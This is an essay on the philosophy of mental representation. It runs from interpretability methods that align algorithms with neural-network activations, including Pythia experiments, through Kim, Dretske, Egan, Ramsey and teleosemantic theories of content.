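The proof builds the mapping in two stages. The first covers activations that occur in normal runs, and gives each complete pattern its own code number in every coordinate. There are enough real numbers for this because the set of patterns is countable, and so smaller than the set of real numbers. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole pattern and therefore the input, which is enough to determine the value of any variable in any algorithm.

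The second stage deals with interventions. Copying one coordinate from another run produces a combination of code numbers that doesn't occur in normal runs. The algorithm determines the correct answer for this combination, and the mapping sends the combination to an unused pattern of activations for which the network happens to give that answer. There are always infinitely many such patterns, given Assumption 3 and the fact that tiny changes in activations don't alter the answer.

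The first stage uses Chalmers's trick, in which every part keeps a record of every other. He could dismiss it because the records would soon become too large to fit in the universe. In the theorem they need no extra room, because a real number has infinitely many digits and can hold any amount of information. But an actual computer stores each activation in a fixed number of bits, so a single coordinate can distinguish only a limited number of inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that anyone could find these mappings in practice, and Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting.

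They therefore tried to learn such mappings from data. A computer adjusts the mapping until the network's answers after interchange interventions match the algorithm's as often as possible, and the experimenters then measure how often the answers match on new interventions. They compared three kinds of mapping: no change, a rotation, and a flexible non-linear mapping that was a small neural network.

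One experiment used the task with two pairs and a network with three layers of 16 neurons. With rotations, the agreement between network and circuit was good in the early layers and dropped sharply in the third, as in Geiger's earlier work. With the non-linear mapping, agreement was almost perfect in every layer, so the drop may not mean that the network finishes comparing the pairs before the third layer. Agreement exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights, which had learned nothing.

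One candidate algorithm was harder to fit. It copies the first item into an internal variable and does the rest in a single step. Agreement stayed at around 50% for all three kinds of mapping. When the experimenters trained the mapping on only 1,000 interventions, it reached over 99% on those same interventions, so it could memorise a small set but couldn't learn a general rule.

The other experiment used Pythia, a family of language models. The models had to complete sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The algorithm has one internal variable, for whether the giver is named first or second. Of the four model sizes tested, only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the non-linear mapping achieved perfect agreement in models of all four sizes when their weights were random. It could also align the algorithm with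 the smaller trained models, which had not learned the task, though less well.

These models violate assumption 5, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A random network can't be using a variable for who gives the mango to whom, since its answers are no better than chance. The mapping must have learned to do the task itself, with the network doing little more than storing the input.

### Which mappings to allow

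An obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model, agreement under a linear mapping rose during training at about the same time as the model's performance, as one would hope if the method detects something in the model. Geiger and colleagues add that later stages of the system can plausibly also pick up information easily if a linear readout can recover it.

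It is hard to find a principled reason for the limit. Researchers often justify it with the linear representation hypothesis, according to which networks encode information along straight directions in the space of activations. But some small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, store a symbol's position in the sequence by the size of the activation along a direction, and no rotation separates the positions. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. But as Sutter and colleagues point out, a method that assumes linear coding can't provide much evidence for it. They recommend deciding case by case, and admit that they lean towards the linear result without having an argument for it. The limit also fails to exclude the trick with the robot's registers, since averages and differences are linear.

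Geiger and colleagues put more weight on prediction. An explanation of how a child does the task with shapes and faces should also let us predict what the child will do with shapes and arrows. If the child has something like the original circuit and can tell "up" from "down", the arrows only need to reach the inputs A₃ and A₄, and the rest of the circuit works as before. If the child fails, B₂ doesn't represent sameness in general, but at best sameness of faces.

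A result from Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. In their main experiment with Pythia, the sentences used to train and test the mapping contained the same names. When they repeated the experiment on the largest model with new names in the test sentences, the non-linear mapping no longer worked for the random network. For the trained network, it still worked perfectly, and the linear mapping worked reasonably well. Testing on new inputs therefore distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't, without assuming linear coding.

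The test can also give different results for different inputs. A mapping might hold for new names but fail on sentences with a new structure, and then the variable it finds would have a narrower role than the algorithm suggests. Successful prediction also does not guarantee that the variable is the right one. If registers A and B always agree, their average predicts the robot's behaviour on every new trial as well as A does, until something changes one register without changing the other.

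## Whether content causes anything or only its physical carrier does

Overwriting a register, or copying activations from one run of a network into another, changes a vehicle, the physical carrier of some content. If behaviour then changes, the vehicle affects behaviour. This doesn't show that the content does too, because the same voltage or activation might have had the same effect whatever it represented.

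Dretske illustrated the worry with a soprano who sings a high note and shatters a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass breaks because of the sound's pitch and loudness, and it would have broken even if the sound had meant nothing. Register A in the robot seems similar. Zero volts in A sends the robot left, and the motor would respond the same way if zero volts stood for something else.

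Only some of a cause's properties explain its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the example of a square paperweight dropped into soft clay. The paperweight's shape explains the shape of the dent and its mass explains the depth, but its colour explains neither. Most philosophers in this debate agree that brain states cause movements, but they disagree about whether a brain state's content helps explain those movements, as the paperweight's mass helps explain the dent, or is irrelevant to them, as its colour is.

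Meaning affects people who understand it, as when a soprano's words make a listener cry. Bernache (2021), in *The explanatory function of the notion of internal representation*, argues that we can't explain the effects of internal states in the same way, by saying that one part of the brain understands another part's states. On the theories Bernache criticises, a person understands a sentence by forming an internal state with the same content. If the brain had to understand that state too, it would need another state with that content, and so on without end. The state might instead act through its electrical and chemical properties, which need no interpreter, but then its content seems to cause nothing.

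Dretske held that a theory on which meaning is not causally relevant "can be rejected at the outset". *Dretske and the causality of reasons* disagrees, arguing that a reason can explain an action without causing it. In its example, a man is leaving to visit a friend when his wife asks him to post a letter. The visit helps explain why he posted the letter, though her request moved him to do it. But if he had stayed at home, she wouldn't have asked, so the visit was also a cause by an interventionist standard.

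### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known argument that mental properties have no causal work to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* names four principles behind it. Applied to content, they are roughly:

1. **Mental causation:** a state's having a certain content sometimes causes a bodily movement.
2. **Physical completeness:** every bodily movement that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
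3. **Irreducibility:** having that content is not the same thing as having some physical property.
4. **Exclusion:** if a movement has one sufficient cause, nothing else causes it as well, apart from rare coincidences such as two stones hitting a window at the same moment.

These claims can't all be true. If a physical property of the brain state is enough to cause the movement, and the content is a different property, then exclusion implies that the content doesn't cause the movement.

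Kim was willing to give up irreducibility. Philosophers accept it largely because very different physical states seem able to realise the same mental property. People and octopuses, for example, can presumably both be in pain, although their nervous systems differ greatly. Kim responded by splitting pain into human pain, octopus pain and so on, and identifying each with its own physical basis. On this view, pain is no longer a single kind of thing.

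Other philosophers object that the argument doesn't depend on anything specific to minds, so it would also imply that biological and geological properties, which many different arrangements of particles can realise, have no effects. Kim thought this missed the point, because the question is *how* such properties can have effects when physical ones already seem sufficient.

Exclusion is probably the weakest of the four principles. If a man steps on a woman's toe, both he and his foot hurt her, and these causes don't compete because the foot is part of him. Several philosophers think the causal powers of a mental property are similarly part of the causal powers of its physical basis.

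In Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's more modest account, program explanation, only physical properties produce effects, and higher-level properties play a different role. In a stock example, a sealed flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. Particular molecules break the glass, but if they didn't, others would. Pettit, in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, says that a higher-level property programs for an effect if its actual physical basis produces the effect and any other possible basis would have done so too. The property also *makes a difference* if its absence programs for the absence of the effect.

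We can apply both definitions to Sophie, the pigeon who pecks only at red things. A target's being scarlet programs for a peck, since any shade of scarlet would do. But it doesn't make a difference in Pettit's sense, because a target that wasn't scarlet might be crimson, and she would still peck. The target's being red meets both definitions, in line with proportionality.

Kim replied to Jackson and Pettit that such properties only give us information about the real causes. Bliss and Fernandez, in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, argue that Jackson and Pettit's account works for higher-level properties but not for higher-order ones, though it was meant to cover both. As philosophers often draw this distinction, boiling is higher-level because it belongs to the water as a whole, while a higher-order property is one that a thing has by having some other property with the right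 causal role. If content depends on causal role, it may be a higher-order property, and by Bliss and Fernandez's argument the account would not cover it.

Content also programs for behaviour only while the wiring stays the same. If the builder crosses the leads to the robot's motor, the state that stood for "food on the left" produces a right turn. The account starts from the existing wiring, so it doesn't explain why a state with this content came to have this effect.

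Interventionists go further than Jackson and Pettit and count higher-level properties as causes in the full sense. Suppose a monkey's brain has a thousand firing patterns that all carry the content "snake nearby", and the monkey climbs a tree whenever one of them occurs. As with Sophie and red, it makes a difference whether any of these patterns occurs, but not which one. Christian List and Peter Menzies use this idea of difference-making to explain away Kim's problem, though Pettit thinks program explanation does so more simply. Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, argues more broadly that Kim's premises don't fit well with any systematic view of causation.

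A critic might insist on a stricter test that removes the mental property while keeping the physical properties fixed. Suppose a man decides to turn on a light. If his brain had the same physical properties without amounting to a decision, he would presumably still flip the switch, so the decision looks irrelevant. Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer answer that the test also works in reverse. If he had made the same decision with different physical properties, he would still have flipped the switch, yet no one concludes that his physical properties are irrelevant. Louise Antony objects that LePore and Loewer can't use this reply to defend Donald Davidson's theory, as they intended, because the theory denies that strict laws govern what decisions cause. Her objection seems less of a problem for a robot or a trained animal, whose states have quite dependable effects.

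Interventionism therefore answers Kim well, but it does not yet answer Dretske's worry about the soprano, because higher-level properties can be causes without content being one of them. The variable "one of the thousand patterns occurs" predicts the monkey's climbing exactly as well as "the monkey's brain represents a snake", without any reference to snakes.

### Physical duplicates with different contents

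The second argument relies on externalism, the view that what a state represents depends partly on the surroundings and history of whoever is in it. PhilPapers' *externalism and mental causation* gives the example of someone who believes that the water in a bucket is frozen and puts it over a fire. On another planet, a physically identical twin lives among a substance that seems just like water but isn't H₂O. The twin's belief is about that substance, but the twin puts the bucket over a fire with exactly the same movements. The argument runs:

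1. Physical duplicates that receive the same stimuli make the same movements.
2. Physical duplicates can have states with different contents.
3. So a state's content can differ, while everything inside the body stays the same, without any difference in movement.
4. A property of a state causes a movement only if changing that property, while everything else inside the body stays the same, would change the movement.
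5. So content doesn't cause movements.

This is harder to answer than Kim's argument. LePore and Loewer could complain that holding the physical properties fixed is an unfair test. But if externalism is true, content really can vary while the brain and the movements stay the same.

Dretske compared the situation to a vending machine. A coin is a quarter because a United States mint made it, but the machine responds only to features such as size and weight, so a good enough counterfeit would also work. Some philosophers reply that duplicates share a "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside them, and that this content moves their bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to claiming that the quarter and the counterfeit share a "narrow value". It is hard to see what narrow value has to do with ordinary value, and narrow content may have as little to do with what a belief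 is about.

Another reply rejects the fourth premise and considers more realistic alternatives. If a woman hadn't believed there was water in front of her, she wouldn't have reached for the glass, because her brain would have been in a different state, whatever happens on other planets. Similarly, the obvious alternative to "food on the left" is "food on the right", which requires a different voltage and sends the robot the other way. The soprano's words fail even this test, since other words at the same pitch would also have broken the glass.

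If a system would have behaved differently had its internal state had a different content, then content is a reliable guide to what the system will do, but this doesn't show that content causes anything. A vending machine that accepts a quarter would probably have rejected the coin if it hadn't been a quarter, since it would then have been a dime or a nickel. Nobody concludes from this that the machine responds to where coins were made, even though that is part of what makes a coin a quarter.

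A third reply is that content explains actions rather than movements. The twins make the same movements, but only one is trying to melt *water*, and the content of that twin's belief explains the difference. This is true, but trivially so, since we call the action "trying to melt water" only because of the belief behind it.

Success is a better candidate than movement for an effect of content. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski apply Woodward's account of causation to internal states that work like maps, whose parts are related to each other as places in the world are. They ask whether changing how closely the map resembles its target changes how well the system performs. If we distort the map in a rat's brain, the rat takes wrong turns. If we then rebuild the maze to match the distorted map, the rat finds its food again. The rat's movements depend on the map alone, but its success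 depends on the match between map and maze, so Gładziejewski and Miłkowski conclude that the match is a cause of success.

Bernache (2025), in *An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content*, replies that this is true of many parts that represent nothing. For example, changing the tread on a car's tyres may make it skid, and changing the road surface to suit the new tread makes it grip again. Success depends on a match between tyre and road, but the tread doesn't represent the road. Bernache sees one difference between a representation and such a "bare component", which is that the representation is *supposed* to match its target. It is difficult to show that this difference has any causal significance.

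### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske tried to show this by distinguishing two kinds of cause. When the temperature in a house falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the thermostat turns on the heating. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is what someone did in wiring the thermostat to turn on the heating rather than the washing machine.

Dretske applied this to animals that learn. Let C be an internal state and M a movement. According to Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, the account goes as follows:

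1. C indicates some condition F. This means that, given certain background conditions, C occurs only when F holds.
2. When C leads to M while F holds, the animal gets a reward, and learning strengthens the link from C to M.
3. Learning thus recruits C as a cause of M *because* C indicates F. This gives C the function of indicating F.
4. From then on, C represents F. It can also misrepresent, because it can fail to do what it has the function of doing.

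Suppose a hungry rat learns to press a bar for food. Seeing the bar triggers an internal state, C, whose electrical properties produce the pressing movement, M. Dretske accepts this, but he holds that behaviour is the whole process of C causing M, and that explaining why C causes *this* movement requires mentioning that C indicated the bar. If C had come and gone regardless of the bar, pressing whenever C occurred wouldn't have led to food, so learning wouldn't have linked C to pressing. By contrast, when a soprano's singing shatters a glass, the meaning of her words had no part in making the glass sensitive to the sound.

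The account also solves the problem of the duplicates, since duplicates can have different histories and so different structuring causes. But it doesn't fully explain the robot's wiring. The builder might have connected register A because it carried information about the food. That would explain why the builder didn't use a register full of noise, but not why the builder chose A over register B, which carried exactly the same information.

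Many critics complain that the account explains the wrong thing. A pupil raises her hand because she wants the teacher's attention *now*, but her brain acquired its wiring long before. Ludwig imagines someone who came into existence five minutes ago. We would still explain what this person does by citing reasons, without mentioning any learning history. Dretske could reply that such a person has no beliefs yet, which is consistent but hard to accept.

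Ludwig also objects that behaviour is more flexible than Dretske's explanation allows. The belief that someone has insulted me might lead me to answer back, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. Dretske's explanation covers only the movement that learning linked to C. If C later causes a movement it has never caused before, that learning doesn't explain it. This problem is serious for human beliefs, but much less so for the rat's bar press.

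Ludwig's main objection is about timing. C represents F only once learning has recruited it, and by then C already causes M. So C's *representing* F can't be what explains why it came to cause M. Its earlier *indicating* of F does that. Ludwig shows this by putting Dretske's definition into the explanation it was meant to support. "C causes M because C represents F" becomes, in simplified form:

C causes M because (C causes some movement because C indicated F).

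The part in brackets is the claim that one fact explains another. But whatever explains why C causes M should also explain why C causes some movement, and the bracketed claim can't explain that because it already contains it. The explanation is just that C indicated F. It would work if Dretske redefined representation as having indicated something, but then almost everything, including tree rings, would represent.

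Dretske replied that content explains by pointing to the property that was causally responsible. Ludwig wonders why we wouldn't then mention that property directly. The objection seems right about content, but it doesn't undermine much of Dretske's account, because the information C carried was there before the wiring and helps explain the wiring.

### If use determines content, can content explain use?

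In 2025 Bernache extended this charge to a whole family of theories. Input theories hold that the causes of an internal state fix its content. Output theories hold that its effects do, or more exactly what it contributes to the system's activity. Bernache counts Ruth Millikan's theory as an output theory, along with Shea's and the one that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski seem to assume. The argument is short:

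1. On an output theory, a state has content because it plays a certain causal role.
2. If a state has content because of its causal role, its content can't explain why it plays that role.
3. So content doesn't explain what the state does, and is only a by-product of it.

Bernache grants that output theories pick out real internal states and give them definite contents, but argues that the states acquire those contents too late for the contents to have any effect. Input theories avoid this problem because a state has its content before the system uses it. However, they have to explain how a state's causal role came to fit its content, and it isn't clear that content helps with that either.

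Robert Cummins and colleagues had already argued that content must come before use. Training a neural network adjusts the strengths of its connections to correct its early mistakes. They ask why those early responses count as errors if the network's input patterns have no content until the network can use them. Bernache answers that the task may be enough to make a response wrong. This seems right for artificial networks. A training program compares the network's output with the correct answer. For this to work, the patterns must carry information about the answer, but they don't have to be true or false.

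The second premise of Bernache's argument is less secure than it looks, because use continues over time. A banknote is money because people have accepted it, and its being money explains why they will accept it tomorrow. This explanation is not viciously circular, because the acceptance that makes the note money comes first. Content fixed by past use might explain later use in the same way. If the bar stops delivering food, the rat eventually stops pressing it, so the link between C and M survives partly because C has remained correct since it acquired its content.

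The comparison is limited, however, since shopkeepers accept banknotes because they know the notes are money, whereas neurons know nothing about the contents of the signals they receive. The rat's link stays in place because C still correlates with the bar, and we can say that without mentioning content.

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Shea raised a related difficulty about using truth to explain success. Suppose a belief is true when the conditions that enabled beliefs of its kind to lead to success are present. Then "she succeeded because her belief was true" comes close to "she succeeded because the conditions for success were present". Shea proposed a modified theory to avoid this problem. Artiga argues that the standard theory has a satisfactory reply and that Shea's version has no advantage over it.

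### Egan's gloss and the face cells

If information and wiring explain behaviour, scientists may not need content at all. Egan thinks they need it only to present their results. On her view, the explanation of a cognitive capacity, which she calls the "theory proper", has three parts: the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the structures and processes that compute it, and the facts about what its internal states normally correlate with in the environment. She calls content a "gloss" that helps readers see how the theory relates to a capacity such as recognising a face.

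Content would have to meet two conditions to belong to the theory proper. First, scientists would have to tell internal states apart partly by their contents, so that a change of content would be a change in the system. Second, a natural relation would have to determine those contents, independently of anyone's interests. Egan thinks content meets neither condition. A group of cells might respond equally well to faces, to face-like shapes, and to two dots above a curved line. On Egan's view, a researcher who says that the cells represent *faces* has picked the description that readers will find most useful.

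In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, a reply in *Philosophy of Science*, Heemskerk (2025) accepts both conditions and argues that one well-known experiment meets them. In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao studied how cells in the brains of macaque monkeys respond to faces. They marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces, then used a statistical method to find the 25 combinations of landmark positions that accounted for most of the variation in shape. The first combined hairline, face width and eye height. Another 25 dimensions described appearance, such as skin texture and hue, independently of shape. Each face thus became a list of 50 numbers.

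Chang and Tsao generated new faces by choosing these numbers at random, showed them to monkeys and recorded from single cells. By averaging the faces according to how strongly a cell fired, they found the cell's "axis", another list of 50 numbers, which gives how much each dimension affects its firing. A cell's response to a face is then roughly the dot product of its axis *a* and the face *x*:

response ≈ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₅₀x₅₀

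A cell whose axis is zero on every appearance dimension responds the same way to two faces that differ only in skin texture. On average, cells responded to about six dimensions. Cells in two neighbouring areas, ML and MF, responded mostly to shape, while cells in a third area, AM, responded mostly to appearance. These findings count against the idea that each cell stands for a particular individual. Chang and Tsao could also use recordings from only about 200 cells to reconstruct quite accurately the faces the monkeys had seen.

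Heemskerk argues that both kinds of cell compute the same function, a dot product, so the function can't distinguish them. Location can't either, since each area contains some cells of the other kind. Chang and Tsao distinguish the cells by what they encode, shape or appearance, and Heemskerk takes this to be their content. The content is shape in the technical sense of those 25 dimensions, not "face", which the experiment never defines.

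Heemskerk holds that a change in this content is a change in the system only if it alters what the system does in exercising a capacity or how it does it. Suppose all faces became as flat as a mannequin's but each gave off its own sound, and the cells came to encode these sounds instead of shapes. The monkey might no longer recognise faces. If it still did, it would do so in a different way.

This only works if we attribute to a state only the content that the rest of the brain can decode. Heemskerk imagines a neuron that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, connected to neurons that respond to any rate above 50 as they would to 50. An experimenter can tell green from blue by this neuron's firing rate, but the difference in rate has no effect on the rest of the system.

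Egan has some good replies. Multiplying by two and multiplying by three are different functions, and so are dot products with two different axes, so the mathematics may distinguish the cells. Heemskerk anticipates this and answers, correctly, that the numbers in an axis mean little until we know which features of faces they measure. But the third part of Egan's theory proper already includes what cells normally respond to. Heemskerk thinks this part is too broad, because faces also occur with hands and much else that plays no role in recognising them. What the cells can detect and what later areas can decode narrow the options considerably. But these are facts about information and wiring, which Egan could add to her theory while still calling "represents" a gloss.

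The imagined switch from shape to sound doesn't help with physical duplicates either, because it changes the signals that reach the cells as well as the content.

Heemskerk's thesis, *How Informational Teleosemantics Works* (2024), offers a more definite rule, on which a state's content is the item in the environment that shares the most mutual information with it, among those that could be relevant to the capacity in question. The thesis also uses a notion of function that doesn't depend on history, which avoids the complaint that Dretske's contents belong to the past. But the rule still relies on what the rest of the brain does with a state, and Chang and Tsao mainly showed what they could decode themselves. They hypothesize that the monkey's brain decodes shape in the same way, and Heemskerk agrees that this needs further testing.

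## What it takes for a system to use the information

If later parts of a monkey's brain respond to the face cells, then the cells make a difference to what the monkey does. They may still not represent anything, because the parts of much simpler things also affect one another. Pulling a gun's trigger reliably moves the firing pin, which sets off the cartridge, but hardly anyone would say that the pin's movement represents the trigger.

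Requiring that the effect fit the content doesn't help. If a gun's firing pin had the content "someone has pulled the trigger", setting off the cartridge would fit that content perfectly.

### The job description challenge

The philosopher William Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, asks for a job description, an account of what a state has to do inside a physical system to serve as a representation. If a biologist calls something in an organ a pump but can say only that it absorbs a certain chemical, the biologist has mislabeled a sponge. Ramsey thinks that many theories of brains and neural networks make the same mistake by calling mere relays representations.

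Explaining where a state's content comes from doesn't explain how the state serves as a representation. A compass needle is about magnetic north because its position depends on magnetic north. Someone could understand this without knowing that people use compasses to find their way, and so without knowing how the needle serves as a representation. A brain has no person inside it to read its states, so a theory of internal states has to give the reader's role to some mechanical process.

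A definition of representation is too broad if any process can count as using the information. Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed that X designates Y for a process if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. Ramsey points out that his digestion takes in a beer and then behaves differently depending on what else he has eaten, so by Newell's definition the beer designates the other food.

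Ramsey accepts internal maps and models as representations, but not detectors. He uses the firing pin, among other examples, to argue against what he calls the receptor notion, on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. On this notion, rust would also represent water and oxygen. As Akagi explains in *Representation Re-construed*, Ramsey thinks neuroscientists rely on the receptor notion when they say that cells in the visual cortex represent edges.

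Rupert (2018) defends detectors in *Representation and mental representation*, arguing that this reasoning would abolish most of science. Electrostatic forces act everywhere, including when cells transcribe DNA, yet nobody concludes that the concepts of molecular biology explain nothing. Detection might likewise occur in guns and immune systems and still be an ingredient of mental representation. Rupert reports Ramsey's reply that he doesn't mind the shared ingredient, but objects that a detector seems to do the same *job* in a brain as in a gun, which is to pass on a cause.

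Rupert therefore adds three conditions. A detector has to belong to a system whose parts together produce intelligent behaviour, it has to help direct behaviour at the thing it detects, and its role has to depend on distinctively cognitive processes, such as the error correction that trains a neural network. His example is a unit in someone's brain that tracks an acquaintance called John. The unit helps this person say "Hi, John" and bring John the thing he asked to borrow last time. If the person once says "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom, a scientist could conclude that the unit detects "John or Tom". Rupert compares this conclusion to overfitting in statistics, because the new label fits one odd greeting but will probably predict future behaviour worse.

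Rupert is right that an ingredient can be common and still matter. The firing pin fails his first condition, since guns don't behave intelligently. But his conditions depend heavily on which behaviour counts as intelligent and which processes count as cognitive, and he expects cognitive scientists to revise their views on both. Akagi makes the dependence on the observer explicit by arguing that scientists ascribe representations only to things they see as organisms, with goals, behaviour and mechanisms that produce the behaviour. Herbert, a robot that wandered round a laboratory at MIT collecting soda cans, is a borderline case because people are only half willing to see it that way. Akagi's account plausibly describes scientists' habits, but it can't settle whether Herbert's sensor states represent cans for Herbert because, as Akagi acknowledges, it concerns the person ascribing the representation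 more than the machine.

Martínez (2025), in *The information-processing perspective on representation*, looks instead for signs that a signal exists in order to carry information. Sending information well is hard because the signal should preserve what matters for the task, use as little capacity as possible, and need only simple machinery to encode and decode it. Compression and protection against errors are evidence that a system has been solving this problem, and a firing pin has neither. Register A in the robot is also a doubtful case by this test, since it only copies the sensor.

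### States that direct action

Ramsey's examples mostly concern states that carry information about the world. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks the same question about "directive" states, such as intentions and motor commands, which shape what a system does. A trigger, the directive counterpart of a mere detector, is a state that reliably causes one particular behaviour. A heartbeat makes the blood distribute oxygen without instructing it to. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts, and Ward sees no benefit in calling the firing a command.

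On Ward's account, a directive state represents an outcome only if it could bring about that outcome through different behaviours. For example, a state of a monkey's premotor cortex can lead to grasping. The monkey will use different fingers and movements depending on whether the object is slippery or oddly shaped and where its hand starts. Citing the outcome explains why the monkey keeps succeeding even though its movements vary. The state meets this condition even if the monkey has always grasped in the same way, provided it would use other fingers if it lost one.

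The state also has to make a *specific* contribution, so that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. This requirement excludes the parts of the cerebellum that keep the body balanced, which are necessary for throwing a ball but don't represent throwing.

Much depends on what counts as a different behaviour. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and a motor neuron acts on its muscle at several junctions, so perhaps they too can behave in several ways. Ward considers two replies. The first is that the scientific context determines which differences matter, but then whether a state represents something depends on what scientists are trying to explain. The second is that two behaviours are different only if the part of the system that responds to the state treats them differently. Ward admits that this might be circular or only move the problem elsewhere.

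By this standard, register A in the robot is a trigger, because "left" always produces the same turn. Suppose the builder adds a steering unit that takes the robot round chairs and over carpets to the side given by A. The register's voltages are the same as before, but the new unit lets "left" bring the robot to a place by many routes, so "left" might now pass the test. Ward accepts that many states neuroscientists call motor commands would fail the test, and regards this as a strength of the account.

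### Error as a failure of function

An account of what a state must do to represent the world also has to allow for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. On the crudest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Since both cats and paper have caused this state, it represents "cat or crumpled paper", and the person has made no mistake. Anything else that caused the state would also become part of what it represents. This is the disjunction problem, and correlation can't solve it, because the state correlates more closely with cats-or-paper than with cats.

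Biologists' concept of function allows for failure. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it secretes none. On the usual, "etiological" account, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its kind did that led natural selection to preserve them. Hearts pump and thump, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so thumping is not a function of the heart. "Teleosemantic" theories explain content in terms of functions like these. They disagree mainly about which part of the system has the relevant function, and what kind of history gave it that function.

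For **Dretske**, a state gets its function through the individual's own learning, which recruits the state because of what it indicates. Rupert illustrates this with a state that is usually caused by cows and sometimes by horses. Strictly, the state indicates only "cow or horse", since it can occur without a cow. If the state makes someone fetch a milking stool, this helps only when the animal is a cow, so only cows strengthen the link between the state and fetching the stool. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating cows. When a horse later causes it, the state misrepresents the horse as a cow.

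Millikan explains a state's content through its consumer, the part of a system that takes the state as input and acts on it. The content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer's response to help, on the past occasions when consumers of this kind helped their owners survive or reproduce. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover, and diving helps if there is danger. The slap therefore means danger, even if beavers often slap at harmless noises, as long as it has been right often enough for diving to benefit them overall. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) analyses a monkey's alarm call in the same way.

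Neander looks at the part of the system that produces the state. A visual system may have the function of going into a certain state in response to red, because natural selection favoured ancestors whose visual systems did so. The state then represents red. It misrepresents if something other than red causes it, as may happen in colour blindness or an illusion of colour contrast.

**Shea** starts with a "task function", an outcome that a system produces robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Something in the system's history must also have stabilised the outcome. Natural selection may have favoured earlier systems for producing it, feedback may have taught the system to produce it, or producing it may have helped the individual to survive. A review, *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea*, gives earthworms as an example of the last kind, because their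 burrowing makes the soil better for them. Design can also supply a task function. For Shea, a state represents a condition if a relation between them, such as a correlation, helps to explain how the system performs its task function. The state is wrong when it occurs without the condition.

On all four theories, a state can be false even when its present causes and effects are normal. The theories also explain why a state's effect can fail to fit its content. On Millikan's theory, "left" in register A of the robot with crossed leads still means that the food is on the left, because that is where the food had to be for the robot to succeed when the wiring was intact. But if the builder had crossed the leads from the beginning and also reversed the sensor, the same voltage would have meant "right".

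### Near causes and far ones

A state can misrepresent only what is far enough removed from it. Dretske noticed this problem in some marine bacteria that can't tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets and follow the magnetic field down to oxygen-free mud. An experimenter can use a bar magnet to lead them up into water with oxygen, which kills them. If the magnets have the function of indicating where there is no oxygen, they have misrepresented it. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have represented it correctly. Selecting magnets that indicated the mud also meant selecting magnets that indicated the field, since these bacteria had no other way to find the mud.

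Dretske's first solution was to require learning. If an animal can always learn new ways to detect the same distant thing, there is no fixed list of nearer causes that its state could represent instead. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list is eventually complete. The requirement would also mean that innate perceptual states have no content. Dretske later dropped learning as a condition for having content, but kept it for content that explains behaviour.

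Neander's solution seems better, because it relies on the order of means and ends. Let C be a distant thing, P a nearer link in the causal chain and R the internal state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R represents C and not P if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to P, this was because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

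Eyes respond to light from a chair as a means of responding to the chair, not vice versa. The same reasoning can decide whether the robot's register A is about the food or the sensor's reading, if a builder's purposes can stand in for natural selection. The builder made the register respond to the sensor as a means of making it respond to the food. So "left" is about the food, and it is false whenever the sensor indicates the wrong side.

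### Fly, food or small dark thing

The order of means and ends distinguishes a fly from its image on the retina, but it doesn't settle which of the fly's properties a frog represents. In the simplified story that philosophers use, a frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, so it will swallow an airgun pellet as well as a fly.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog's internal state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If all the small, dark, moving things near ancestral frogs were flies, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. Even if two properties always occur together, only one of them may have helped frogs survive, just as the heart's pumping helps an animal survive but the thumping that accompanies it doesn't.

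This reply works for the heart but not for the frog, because both properties helped the frog. Frogs got food *by* detecting small, dark, moving things. Neander describes a similar chain in antelopes. A gene changes the shape of haemoglobin, so the antelope takes up more oxygen, climbs higher, finds better pasture and has more offspring. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects. The theories therefore need to specify which link in the chain fixes the content, and they differ on which one it is.

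| Theory | What the frog's state represents | A healthy frog snaps at a pellet | A frog with brain damage snaps at a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | frog food | error | error |
| Dretske | undecided: "small dark thing" or "food" | undecided | error |
| Neander | something small, dark and moving | no error | error |
| Shea | roughly, food | error | error |

On Millikan's theory, the consumer is the frog's prey-catching system, and the state represents food because catching things kept frogs alive only when the things were food. Neander answers that a frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value and that selection can't have favoured a sensitivity no frog had, so the state represents only what the eyes respond to. By Shea's rule, the state represents food, because its correlation with food explains most directly how frogs feed themselves. Its correlation with small dark things explains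 this only because such things are usually food.

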